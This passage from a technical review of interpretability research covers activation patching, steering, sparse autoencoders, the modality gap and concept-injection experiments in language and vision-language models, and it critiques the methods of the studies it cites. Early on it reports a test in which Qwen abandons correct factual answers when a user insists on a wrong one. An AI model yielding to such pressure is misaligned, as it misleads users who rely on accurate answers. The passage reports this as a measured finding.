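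The other study, Jeong's *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), involves only text. It computed vectors for 21 emotions in several language models. The tables for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B had a correlation of 0.81, close to the average of 0.83 for ten pairs of models. Yet when a user kept insisting on a wrong answer to a factual question, Qwen gave up its correct answer in eight of ten scenarios and Llama in two. Llama also followed formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three sentences, more closely than Qwen, with an average score of 0.85 against 0.61.

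Jeong concludes that these differences arise downstream of the emotion vectors. That may be right, but neither test has much to do with emotion, so there was little reason to expect the vectors to predict the results. It would be better to test whether a model that places "afraid" and "anxious" closer together also confuses them more often. The overall correlation between two models' closeness rankings is a poor guide to this. With 210 pairs of emotions, the correlation would still be 0.993 if one pair ranked first in one model and 105th in the other, with all the other pairs in the same order.

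The correlation also depends on the method used to compute the vectors. Jeong reports that in Mistral 7B, the table from emotion vectors computed on passages the model read had a correlation of only 0.09 with the table from vectors computed on passages it wrote. By this measure, two different models can look much more alike than a single model analysed with two methods.

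## What do changes to the activations show that similarity scores cannot?

Comparing activations with answers can show that a model tends to confuse concepts whose activations are similar, but something else could cause both the similarity and the confusion. Changing an activation while the model is running tests more directly whether that activation affects the answer. Savietto and colleagues did this when they made models call red objects blue. The method can also show whether a model uses a difference that barely affects cosine similarity.

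### The replacement test

Take a photograph with the mug to the left of the plate (A), one with the mug to the right (B), and the same question for both. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on A and record the activations at one site, such as the image positions at layer 10.
2. Run the model on B, but replace its activations at that site with the ones from A.
3. Let the later layers finish the calculation as usual.
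4. Compare the answer with the answers from ordinary runs on A and on B.

Researchers call this activation patching or an interchange intervention. In the notation of Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, slightly simplified, the patched output is

ŷ = f(x; h ← h(x′))

where f is the model, x is input B, x′ is input A and h is the state at the chosen site.

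Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, measure how far the patched answer moves from one ordinary run towards the other:

shift = (p_B − p_patched) / (p_B − p_A)

Each p is the probability of the correct answer for B. A shift of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means the model now answers as it does for A. If the probability of "right" is 0.92 for B, 0.08 for A and 0.71 after the replacement, the shift is 0.21/0.84 = 0.25. The shift becomes unstable when the two ordinary runs give similar answers, because the denominator is then close to zero. When Kang and colleagues used recoloured pictures instead of mirrored ones, the shift ranged from about −20 to 20, presumably because new colours barely change the probabilities of "left" and "right".

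If the patched run gives A's answer, the patched site holds some difference between the two inputs that later layers can use. The model therefore distinguishes A from B there, however high their cosine similarity is. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that a positive result concerns only this difference. For the mug photographs, the difference could be the relation between the objects or just the mug's position in the picture. The test doesn't show how the model represents what the two photographs have in common.

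If the answer changes to something that fits neither photograph, such as "above", the replacement has probably disrupted the model's calculation, and we learn little about either concept from the test.

If the answer doesn't change at all, the two states are interchangeable at that site, for that question. This does not show that the model treats the concepts as the same, since the difference may affect the answer through another part of the model.

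Replacing too much of the state also makes the test uninformative. If a researcher replaces every position at a layer, and no image features enter later, the remaining layers repeat the run on A, so the test is guaranteed to succeed.

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal states for pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, with their states for ordinary versions of the same pictures. In ten vision-language models, the states for the two versions had an average cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.98, measured somewhat before the layer where "blue" typically overtakes "yellow". The researchers then inserted states from the ordinary picture into runs on the altered one. The table shows how many of 100 answers changed from the colour in the altered picture to the object's usual colour.

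| Model | All positions | Image positions only | Text positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| InternVL2 | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

The first column mostly measures how often a model calls the altered banana blue and the ordinary one yellow, although Nooralahzadeh and colleagues treat it as causal evidence. The second column is more informative. Replacing only the image positions flipped most of the answers, even in LLaVA-1.5, where the average cosine similarity was 0.935, so a difference that looks minor by cosine similarity was enough to determine the answer.

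### Answers that change for the wrong reason

In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) left every pixel in place and mirrored only the position information that the image encoder attaches to each patch, so that a patch from the left edge had the position code of one from the right edge. In three recent models, the answer then matched the answer for a mirrored picture on 84.3% to 93.2% of left/right questions. However, because these questions have only two possible answers, any disturbance that changed the answer would also have produced the one the researchers were hoping for.

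However, shifting the position codes by half the picture's width also flipped most answers. Such a shift can itself put the left object on the right, so randomly shuffling the codes is a better control. Shuffles that happened to reverse the order of the two objects flipped 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points more answers than shuffles that kept it. The models' answers therefore depend on the order, but scrambling the codes also changed many answers when the order stayed the same.

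Kang and colleagues computed a vector for each location by placing objects on a 4 × 4 grid, recording the activation at the object's name in the question, and averaging across objects to remove what was specific to each one. They then added these vectors to the activations at object names in questions about real photographs, choosing the vectors most likely to reverse the answer. Across 11 models, this reversed the model's preference between the correct answer and its opposite in a median of about 64% of cases. To measure the effect of disturbance alone, they also added random vectors of the same length, which reversed the preference in 29.5% of cases. The location vectors clearly have an effect beyond disturbance, but a reversal rate of 30% on a question like this would not be evidence of one.

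A model's preference for one word can cause a similar problem. If the answer is always "above" in the run that supplies the activations, a component that pushes every answer towards "above" will seem to carry spatial information. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) avoids this by asking both "Is the dog above or below the table?" and the same question with the objects swapped, so each answer is correct equally often.

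### Why no effect proves little

In the banana table, replacing the text positions in Qwen2-VL 7B flipped no answers, replacing the image positions flipped 57, and replacing both flipped 82. At least 25 answers therefore changed only when both were replaced. In these cases, the text positions must already have held enough information about the colour to keep the answer at "blue" after the image positions had switched to yellow. Replacing only the text positions did not reveal this because the image positions could supply the same information.

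A patch may also have little effect because the information has not reached the chosen site yet. Patching only the last position, which is standard practice in research on language models, flipped 0–1% of the banana answers because the colour was mostly still at the image positions at that depth. Kang and colleagues likewise found that, for left and right, replacing the image positions had a strong effect in early layers that later faded, while the text positions mattered increasingly with depth. The object names mattered only in a narrow band of middle layers.

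Another possibility is that the intervention covers too few tokens. Cui, Prakash and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL 7B pictures of three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one. They replaced the activations for the left and right squares with those from another picture, chosen so that each colour stayed where it was and only the information about order changed. Replacing the activations only at the tokens covering the squares didn't reliably change the answer. When they also replaced the activations for the strips of background above and below the squares, the answer switched to the colour of the square on the opposite side. The image encoder had apparently spread information about the order across the background, where someone looking for the representation of the left square would be unlikely to search.

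*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* reports a similar result for the components inside an encoder. Patching one attention head at a time had little effect, but patching whole layers had a larger effect.

The language model may also have a backup way to determine the squares' order. To test for one, Cui, Prakash and colleagues removed the order from the image features. They replaced each square's activations with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's with those of an empty picture. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. Swapping only the square tokens had done little in the intact model, but now it changed the answer when done in layers 11 to 20. The language model had computed the order itself once the encoder no longer supplied it.

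Backup components also make the effect of removing a component hard to interpret. GPT-2 small has attention heads that help it complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing the main heads lowered the right name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes that backups usually make up only part of the loss, about 70% in one study, so the original effect often remains visible. But *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) points out that compensation is sometimes complete or even excessive, and can differ between components. Ranking components by the damage their removal causes may therefore put them in the wrong order.

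If replacing the activations for "left of" with those for "right of" at one site doesn't change the model's answer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model merges the two. Stronger evidence would require replacing activations at several sites at once, using prompts that can't be answered correctly without the distinction, and showing, as a positive control, that the same procedure can change some other answer.

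### A duck that is also a rabbit

Ambiguous figures offer a different way to compare representations with answers, because the picture stays the same while its interpretation changes. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) used 83 such figures, 29 of them from Panagopoulou and colleagues' set. The 83 figures include the duck-rabbit drawing and the drawing that can be seen as a young or an old woman. LLaVA-1.6, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, wrote 40 captions for each figure, or 3,320 in total.

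For 38 figures, one reading clearly dominated. For ten others, at least 95% of the captions mentioned neither reading, describing for instance a line drawing of a person. When Agate asked about these ten and named both readings in the question, the model chose one every time, so it had been able to answer in terms of either reading even though the captions left both out.

Agate then looked for the two readings in the image encoder, using a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features trained on the patch activations that the language model receives. For each kind of figure, 15 features responded more to unambiguous pictures of one reading, such as plain ducks, and another 15 responded more to pictures of the other, such as plain rabbits. Both groups were active in 50 of the 69 figures tested (72%). Agate concludes that the encoder usually represents both readings, and that the choice between them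 happens later, in the language model.

This conclusion depends heavily on how "active" is defined. The rabbit features counted as active if their average activation was above the median for pictures of plain ducks, so about half of those pictures would pass the rabbit test. Pictures of plain ducks would also almost always pass the test for duck features, so the procedure would find "both readings" in roughly half of all pictures that have only one reading.

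The 72% is less impressive against that baseline, though it is still 3.7 standard errors above 50% if we treat the figures as independent. The results also vary greatly between groups: both readings were active in all 12 duck/rabbit figures, 13 of 14 wire-frame cubes and 7 of 8 young/old women, but in only 7 of 16 face/vase figures. The threshold alone can't easily explain the results for the first three groups. But many of the plain pictures came from an image generator, and a difference in style between them and the ambiguous drawings could also raise the activations. A stricter threshold, such as one that only 5% of plain ducks pass, would have made the results more convincing.

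Even if both readings are present, one may be much stronger. A yes-or-no criterion can't rule out that the encoder already represents the duck more strongly and the language model's output just reflects that.

Agate then tried to change the captions by adding the average direction of a reading's 15 features to every patch, at six strengths from 0.5 to 16. The model captioned each figure once per strength. Without this steering, it called 11 of the 12 duck/rabbit figures ducks. Steering towards the rabbit produced rabbit captions for two figures at the weakest strength and four at the strongest. Those four captions give the headline rate of 33%, but making the steering 32 times as strong added only two of them.

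In figures with a hidden face, steering towards the face raised the share of captions that mentioned it from 30% to 60%, but steering towards the background left the share that mentioned the background at 50%. For the seven young/old figures in which both readings were active, no steering strength produced a caption that committed to either age.

Agate takes the contrast between ducks and women as evidence that the model does not choose an interpretation in the encoder, but there are too few figures to support this. If steering worked on a third of young/old figures, there would still be a (2/3)⁷, or about 6%, chance of it failing on all seven. Captions are also an insensitive test here. A caption for the duck/rabbit has to name some animal, whereas "a woman with a large hat" fits a woman of any age. The steering did reach the language model, since the captions began to mention hair and exaggerated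 eyelashes. Asking "Is this a young or an old woman?" while steering would show whether it also affected the perceived age.

The study also lacks a comparison with random features, which Agate leaves for later work. These drawings look like rabbits as well as ducks, so any change that weakens the duck interpretation might be enough to produce "rabbit" in an open caption, even though a random change is unlikely to do that for a plain duck. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the four captions depended on the rabbit features in particular.

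### Straight lines and curved paths

Replacing an activation inserts a state that the model produced for some input. Steering along a straight line can create states that no input produces, and the model's answers in those states may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tested how much this matters, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. The model received questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The researchers averaged its activations at layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, this curve is a loop. They fitted a second curve through the average output distributions. It is also a loop, because the model gives neighbouring days most of the probability that it doesn't give the correct day. For each pair of days, they measured the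 distance along the output curve and correlated it with two distances between the activations.

| Task | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The distances along the two curves match closely, but partly because the researchers used the correct order of the concepts to fit the curves. If two curves run through the letters in the same order with roughly even steps, the distance between any two letters on either curve is close to proportional to the number of steps between them, so the correlation will be near 1 whatever shape the curves have. The poor match for straight-line distances is more informative, because it shows that the activations follow a curved path. Two ages can be close in activation space even though the path between them along the curve is long.

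The interventions are better evidence than similarity scores. The researchers replaced the model's activation with points along a path from one day to another, such as Monday to Thursday. When the path followed the curve, the most probable answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. When the path was a straight line, the probability tended to jump between non-adjacent days.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the rest of the model turns the activation into logits by a linear step. At a fraction t of the way along a straight line from h₀ to h₁, the logit of any word is

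l(t) = (1 − t) l(h₀) + t l(h₁)

so halfway along, every logit is the average of its values at the two ends. Here are some invented logits for the path from Monday to Thursday:

| Answer | At Monday | Halfway | At Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Thursday | 0 | 5 | 10 |

With only these four answers, Monday and Thursday each have a probability of about 46% halfway along the line, and Tuesday and Wednesday each have about 4%. "Tuesday" is never the top answer on the line, because its logit is not high at either end and a mixture of the two ends can't have a higher logit than both. The curve passes through the activations that the model produces when the answer is Tuesday, so the logit for "Tuesday" is high there.

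Steering along the curve also kept the outputs closer to those the model produces naturally. Their accumulated distance from the output curve was 0.34 for weekdays and 0.36 for months, compared with 0.93 and 1.09 for steering along straight lines. The researchers then searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve more than a straight line did, although the fit was far from perfect (an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages).

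They repeated the analysis on a small video model trained to predict the next frame of a simulation with a car in a valley. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with only 0.06 for straight-line distances. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the "output distribution" was calculated from the image encoder's own activations, based on how close each one was to the average activation for each position of the car, so the two sets of distances were bound to be related. The predicted frames are a more independent check. Following the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while following the straight path produced blurred or ambiguous cars and then a jump to the end.

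These results suggest caution about using cosine similarity or straight-line distance to judge how close a model places two concepts. In the video model, the car at the wall and the car at the goal had neighbouring activations, although they are at nearly opposite ends of the track. The method has so far worked for concepts with a known order and single-word answers, and more abstract concepts are left to future work. It would be interesting to try the method on the loops of colour vectors that Savietto and colleagues found in vision-language models.

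### Turning a dog into a cat

Sometimes a researcher wants to exchange one concept and leave everything else alone. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, introduces a method for this called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in an activation would change the final activations at the same position and later ones, and averages this over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix J for each layer. If u is the vector that the model uses to score a word at the output, the word's direction at that layer is

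v = Jᵀu

To swap "dog" for "cat", the researcher writes the activation as

h = a v_dog + b v_cat + r

where r is at right angles to both directions, and exchanges a and b. If a is 5 and b is 1, the new activation has 1 of "dog" and 5 of "cat", and r stays exactly as it was.

A small informal experiment did this with LLaVA-1.5, using 39 images from 13 categories. After the swap, the model described a photograph of a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots. Swapping two words unrelated to the picture at the same strength had no such effect. The study of ambiguous figures lacked this kind of control. An exact exchange only made the two animals equal, and a complete switch required a change 1.25 to 1.5 times as large.

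The surviving spots suggest that the model represents the kind of animal separately from its markings. But the method makes this outcome likely, because the swap leaves any information about spots in r unchanged. The spots could still have disappeared if later layers had combined "cat" with the rest of the state to describe a typical cat. For another picture, replacing "car" with "plane" led the model to describe a sky that wasn't there. The swap is precise at the layer where it happens, but its effects can spread in later layers.

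The Anthropic researchers also measured how much of a concept's vector matters for naming it in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They split each vector into a part built from up to 16 word directions, which made up 6–7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another before it answered. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they used the first part for the swap, and in 5% when they used the remainder at the same strength.

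Similarity scores can be high even when two concept vectors differ in the parts that determine what the model would call them. Suppose these parts make up 6% of each vector's variance and are at right angles to each other, while the rest of the two vectors is the same. The cosine between the vectors is then 0.94.

The effect of a swap also depends on the task. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A researcher who tried only the last task would have found no effect and might have concluded that the model doesn't use this representation. By contrast, a single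 swap of "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so Claude uses the same representation of the country to answer all four questions.

### Represented and used

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues, as Millière and Buckner do, that a model may not use the information that researchers can decode from its activations. The paper draws on neuroscience, where the same problem arose earlier. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

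"Used" is arguably not much better defined than "represented". Claude uses its representation of "Spanish" for one task but not another, and Qwen2-VL uses its own record of the squares' order mainly when the encoder's record is missing. So a claim that a model uses a distinction has to specify the task and the state of the rest of the network.

Hu and colleagues also distinguish evidence that a component matters from evidence of what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect reflects disruption to other regions as well as the role of the silenced one. Hu and colleagues recommend stating a component's proposed function and deriving predictions that would distinguish it from the alternatives.

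Cui, Prakash and colleagues used two pictures of coloured squares. In the first, the correct answer was the leftmost square, which was red, and the rightmost was blue. In the second, the correct answer was the rightmost square, which was black. They took the model's state at the last token when it processed the second picture and inserted it at the same point when it processed the first. If the inserted state carried nothing relevant, the answer would stay red. If it carried the position of the correct square, the answer would be blue, the colour at that position in the first picture. If it carried the colour itself, the answer would be black. In Qwen2-VL 7B, the answer was red when they inserted the state at any of layers 0 to 19, blue at layers 20 to 22 and black from layer 23 onwards. The state at the last token therefore carries the position of the correct square a few layers before it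 carries the colour.

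## Are a picture of a thing and the word for it the same concept to the model?

A vision-language model should classify a dog as a mammal whether it is given a photograph of a dog or the word "dog". But when asked whether there is a dog in the picture, it should answer "yes" for the photograph and "no" for a blank picture with the word "dog" beside it. If the model's complete state were identical in both cases, it would get one of these answers wrong. So the model must represent something common to the picture and the word, but also distinguish which of the two it was given.

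Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, tested this second ability in 11 models. Each prompt specified a modality, which is a kind of input such as images or text, and the models had to retrieve information from it. This requires connecting a word like "image" in the prompt with the actual image. The models used both syntactic and semantic signals, and the semantic signals tended to matter more when the two modalities had very different distributions. A difference between image and text activations may therefore be useful to a model.

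A model can have a shared concept for a picture and a word even if their activations have low cosine similarity. Suppose a photograph of a dog produces the activation (1, 1) and the word "dog" produces (1, −1), where the first entry represents "dog" and the second is positive for images and negative for text. Their cosine similarity is 0, but a later layer that uses only the first entry would respond to both in the same way. A layer that uses the second could tell the picture from the word.

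### The modality gap and the Bridge Score

CLIP's training raises the cosines between images and their captions, but matching pairs still don't end up close together. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, compared the output vectors, or embeddings, of CLIP and three other models (SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2). Two images or two texts were far more similar on average than an image and a text, which were almost at right angles. Images and texts each occupy their own narrow cone, and researchers call the separation between the cones the modality gap.

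The gap need not harm matching. Split the image vector a and the text vector t into a shared part γ and a part ω that depends on the modality:

a = γ_a + ω_a

t = γ_t + ω_t

If the two ω parts are at right angles to each other and to both γ parts, then a · t = γ_a · γ_t, so the gap doesn't affect which caption scores highest. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*.

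To find out what the two cones contain, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features on embeddings of images and captions. They gave each feature a Modality Score:

score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

A score of 1 means that the feature is active only for images, and 0 means only for text. Most features, especially the most active, scored close to 0 or 1. The result doesn't depend much on chance in the training. Across five random starting points, the average similarity between matched features was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most active features, which accounted for about 99% of all activation. The unstable features were mostly rare ones, such as one for yaks.

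A feature can be active only for images without representing that something is an image. When Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction to sort embeddings into images and texts, many of the most active features did this well, but a substantial number were close to chance.

They attribute this to how the autoencoder enforces sparsity, by keeping only the strongest activations and setting the rest to zero. Suppose an embedding has three entries, for "giraffe", "image" and "text". A giraffe photograph is (0.4, 0.9, 0) and its caption is (0.4, 0, 0.9). One feature has the direction (0.995, 0.1, 0) and another (0.995, 0, 0.1). Both are almost purely about giraffes, and their cosine is 0.99. On the photograph, the feature with the image component has an activation of 0.49 and the other has 0.40. On the caption, these values are swapped. If the autoencoder keeps only the stronger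 activation, the photograph and the caption will activate different features, although the two features mean practically the same thing.

The Bridge Score is meant to find such pairs. For feature i on the image side and feature j on the text side, it is

B(i, j) = average of zᵢ(image) × zⱼ(caption) × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

where z is a feature's activation, d is its direction, and the average runs over matching images and captions. A pair scores high if the two features tend to be active together and also point in similar directions. The two giraffe features would score well. A feature for savannah grass in images and one for "giraffe" in captions might often be active together, but they would score close to zero if their directions were at right angles.

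The Bridge Scores of all feature pairs sum to the average dot product between the rebuilt image and the rebuilt caption, apart from any constant the autoencoder adds. Each score is therefore the pair's contribution to how well images match their own captions. But CLIP also has to give wrong captions lower similarity. Two features that are active in nearly every image and caption would have a high Bridge Score but be useless for choosing between captions.

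### A different training assumption finds different features

The embedding of the giraffe photograph can also be written as 0.4 of a "giraffe" feature plus 0.9 of an "image" feature, and that of the caption as 0.4 of the same "giraffe" feature plus 0.9 of a "text" feature. This rebuilds both vectors exactly with two active features each, as does using the two separate giraffe features together with "image" and "text". Training an autoencoder only for accuracy and sparsity does not strongly favour either description, but the model has one giraffe concept under the first and two under the second.

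Dhimoïla and colleagues make the choice with what they call the Iso-Energy Assumption. If a concept is truly shared, its feature should have the same energy, meaning the same average squared activation, in images and in text. They encourage this by changing what the autoencoder minimises to

usual loss − β × average of (z_image · z_caption)

where each list of feature activations z has length 1 and β is about 0.0001. The extra term rewards the autoencoder for using the same features for an image and its caption. In the giraffe example, it breaks the tie in favour of the single feature.

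They tried this on six CLIP-like models with a million embeddings. The new autoencoders were about as accurate as ordinary ones. In the smaller CLIP model, for example, they explained 84% of the variance instead of 86%, and in SigLIP2 both kinds explained 88%. But most features were now active for both images and text, and only a few very active ones were specific to one modality.

Dhimoïla and colleagues also measured how much of the match between images and captions came from features active for both modalities, relative to features active for only one. In the smaller CLIP model, this ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.23. They describe the increase as more than tenfold across models, but by their own figures the ratio rose only 1.6- to 3.9-fold in the other five. In four of the six models, the ratio was already above 1 with the ordinary autoencoder.

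Removing the modality-specific features almost closed the gap between images and text. It barely affected the models' ability to find the right caption or image, except in the smaller CLIP model, where the measure of lost recall was 0.125, compared with at most 0.021 in the others. This is better evidence for a shared set of features than the ratio, because it shows that models can match images with captions without the modality-specific features.

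The extra term might create shared features that the model doesn't have. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested for this on artificial data whose true features they knew. When the image and text versions of a concept had different directions, both kinds of autoencoder recovered them equally well, with a matching accuracy of about 0.82. When the directions were the same, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.29 and the one with the extra term scored 0.52. In this test at least, the extra term did not create false sharing, while the ordinary autoencoder missed much of the real sharing.

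### Do the directions really coincide?

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that a shared concept has one direction. They trained separate autoencoders on images and on text, so that neither could influence the other's features. They took 65 object categories from COCO, a collection of labelled photographs with captions. For each category, they found the image feature and the text feature that best indicated it, and compared the two features' directions.

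The average cosine distance between paired image and text features was 0.511, an angle of about 61 degrees. Two autoencoders never learn exactly the same directions, even from the same data, so we would expect some distance. But these pairs were further apart than pairs from two autoencoders trained on the same modality.

A cosine of 0.489 is also far from zero. If each direction is the sum of a shared part and a modality-specific part, and the modality-specific parts are at right angles to each other, the shared part makes up about 49% of the squared length. One could therefore use the same number to argue that the concepts are half shared.

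Lee and colleagues argue that the equal-energy term would merge such directions at a cost. They consider a single concept with an image direction and a text direction whose cosine is ρ. If the weight λ on the extra term is below

λ* = 2(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

the best autoencoder keeps both directions. Above it, the best autoencoder uses one direction halfway between them and loses (1 − ρ)/2 of the average squared activation. With ρ = 0.489, the loss would be 26%, which is large.

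But in their test on real CLIP embeddings, the term raised the reconstruction error only from 0.090 to 0.091, so it can't have merged many important features that were 61 degrees apart. Their other results favour their approach more clearly. When they searched for an image's caption using only the feature activations, the right caption came first 16.0% of the time with separate autoencoders whose features they matched afterwards, compared with 6.1% with one ordinary autoencoder for both modalities and 4.7% with the equal-energy term. Dhimoïla and colleagues had found good retrieval with their features, but the two studies differ in the kind of autoencoder and in what they used for the search.

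Part of the disagreement is about whether to count modality as a separate feature. Lee and colleagues prove that any modality gap implies different directions for at least one concept, but their proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts in the same amounts. If the model can have separate "image" and "text" features, as in the giraffe example, a gap can exist even if every shared concept has a single direction. A constant offset between images and text probably can't explain the whole 61 degrees, though, because each of the separate autoencoders has its own learned constant that could absorb it.

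### Sharing at different depths

Apart from AIMv2, the models in these studies have separate encoders for images and text. In a model like LLaVA, the same layers process both, so how much the two share can change from layer to layer.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on image and text tokens from five layers of LLaVA-NeXT, ranging from layer 8 to layer 24. Human raters described the images that activated a feature and, separately, the texts that activated it. A feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The share of multimodal features grew with depth.

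Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, seem to contradict this. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 4B and created pictures from words:

1. Record the activation at a word such as "Jupiter" at some layer, and subtract the average over 100 other words.
2. Start with a plain grey picture and compute a weighted average of its patch activations at the same layer, after subtracting the activation of a grey picture from each.
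3. Change the picture gradually to raise the cosine between the two vectors, with random shifts and noise to discourage patterns that only this model would respond to.
4. Show the result to a different model, GPT-5, and ask what it depicts.

If GPT-5 recognises Jupiter, the vector for the word must have contained something about what Jupiter looks like. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals, 50% of the activities and 70% of the seasons, but only about 30% of the celebrations. It almost never recognised famous people or nationalities.

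The question put to GPT-5 made the task easier by naming the category ("What animal is in the image if you had to guess?"). For the four seasons, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Without the hint, only animals were reliably recognisable. Many of the pictures also contained written words that described the concept instead of showing it, and Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many. Some of the successes may therefore show only that the model connects printed words with typed ones, rather than pictures of things with the words for them.

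A simpler comparison in the same paper, using photographs of apples and oranges, avoids this problem. In the early layers, the vector for each word was closer to photographs of that fruit than to photographs of the other. In the middle layers, the vectors for both words were closer to random noise than to photographs of either fruit. The synthesised pictures also became unrecognisable in the middle layers, then partly recovered later for some categories. InternVL 3 8B, the other model tested, had no such collapse, so the collapse is not a general feature of vision-language models.

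Both findings can hold because the two studies measure different things. In a space with 2,500 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. A cosine of 0.1 between the vectors for the word "dog" and a typical dog picture would be five times as large as expected by chance, and an optimiser could follow it towards a picture of a dog. Yet the part of each vector that lies along the other would account for only 1% of its squared length, so a sparse autoencoder could easily have separate features for dogs in images and dogs in text. As the overlap grows in later layers, more features would respond to both.

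The Gemma study also removed the average difference between words and pictures before comparing them and searched for the best possible picture, while the raters of LLaVA-NeXT's features judged ordinary images and texts. Wybitul and colleagues note that their method can show that alignment exists but not that it is absent, since the search may have missed a picture that would work. The method also doesn't measure how much of the representation is shared.

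The strongest support for this explanation is that both patterns occur in one model. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) computed a text vector and a picture vector for each of 150 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They then checked whether the text vector nearest to each picture vector belonged to the same concept, which would happen 0.7% of the time by chance.

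| Layer | Nearest text vector is the same concept |
|---|---|
| 13 | 4% |
| 37 | 33% |
| 53 | 67% |

Alignment is about six times the chance level in early layers and much higher in later ones. The rise may be partly an artefact of how the text vectors were made. They came from the last token of a request such as "Tell me about dogs", and early layers may not yet have moved the concept there from the word itself. Wybitul and colleagues took their vectors from the word's own position for this reason.

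Much of the sharing also appears too late to help the model read the picture. In LLaVA-NeXT, setting all the image activations to zero after layer 12 barely changed how coherent the descriptions were, although a coherent description can still be wrong. In one experiment on Gemma 3 27B, the relevant information moved from the image positions to the text positions between layers 15 and 25. At that depth, most picture vectors were probably still closest to the text vector for a concept other than the one pictured.

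### Injecting a concept into the model

The vectors were part of a larger experiment on whether a model can distinguish what is in a picture from what a researcher has put into its activations. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave six vision-language models a picture and a prompt explaining that a researcher might inject a "thought" into the model, separate from the picture. The model had to name the main object it saw, state whether a thought had been injected, and name the thought.

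To inject a concept, they changed the activation h at the chosen tokens to

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

where v is the concept vector with length 1. With α = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the activation. They added it either at the tokens where the model writes its answer or at the image tokens. The picture was plain grey, or it showed the injected concept or something else. A report counted as correct if the model noticed an injection, named the right concept as the thought and did not also claim to see it.

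Gemma 3 27B did this in 34.7% of trials at the best layer, 37. It reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one, and never for random vectors. The same injection produced the concept's exact name 31.3% of the time when the prompt asked about thoughts, but only 3.3% when it asked for the first word that came to mind, so the injection does more than make the model generally likelier to say the word. None of the other five models clearly passed this comparison. Qwen3-VL 8B, for instance, reported an injection in 61% of trials but named the concept in only 3.3%.

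The type of vector and its location made a big difference. The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B with a grey picture:

| Vector | Added at | Reported as seen | Correctly reported as a thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | answer tokens, layer 37 | 22.7% | 34.7% |
| Picture | image tokens, layer 21 | 46.7% | 0% |
| Text | image tokens, every layer tested | 0% | 0% |

The text vector and the picture vector for a concept clearly fail the interchangeability criterion at the image tokens. The picture vector made the model report an object that wasn't there, while the text vector had no more effect than a random one. Rajaram and colleagues had found the same in LLaVA-NeXT, where vectors from images worked well but vectors from text changed the description no better than random vectors. The two weren't interchangeable at the answer tokens in layer 37 of Gemma either, where the picture vector led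 to correct reports in only 4.7% of trials.

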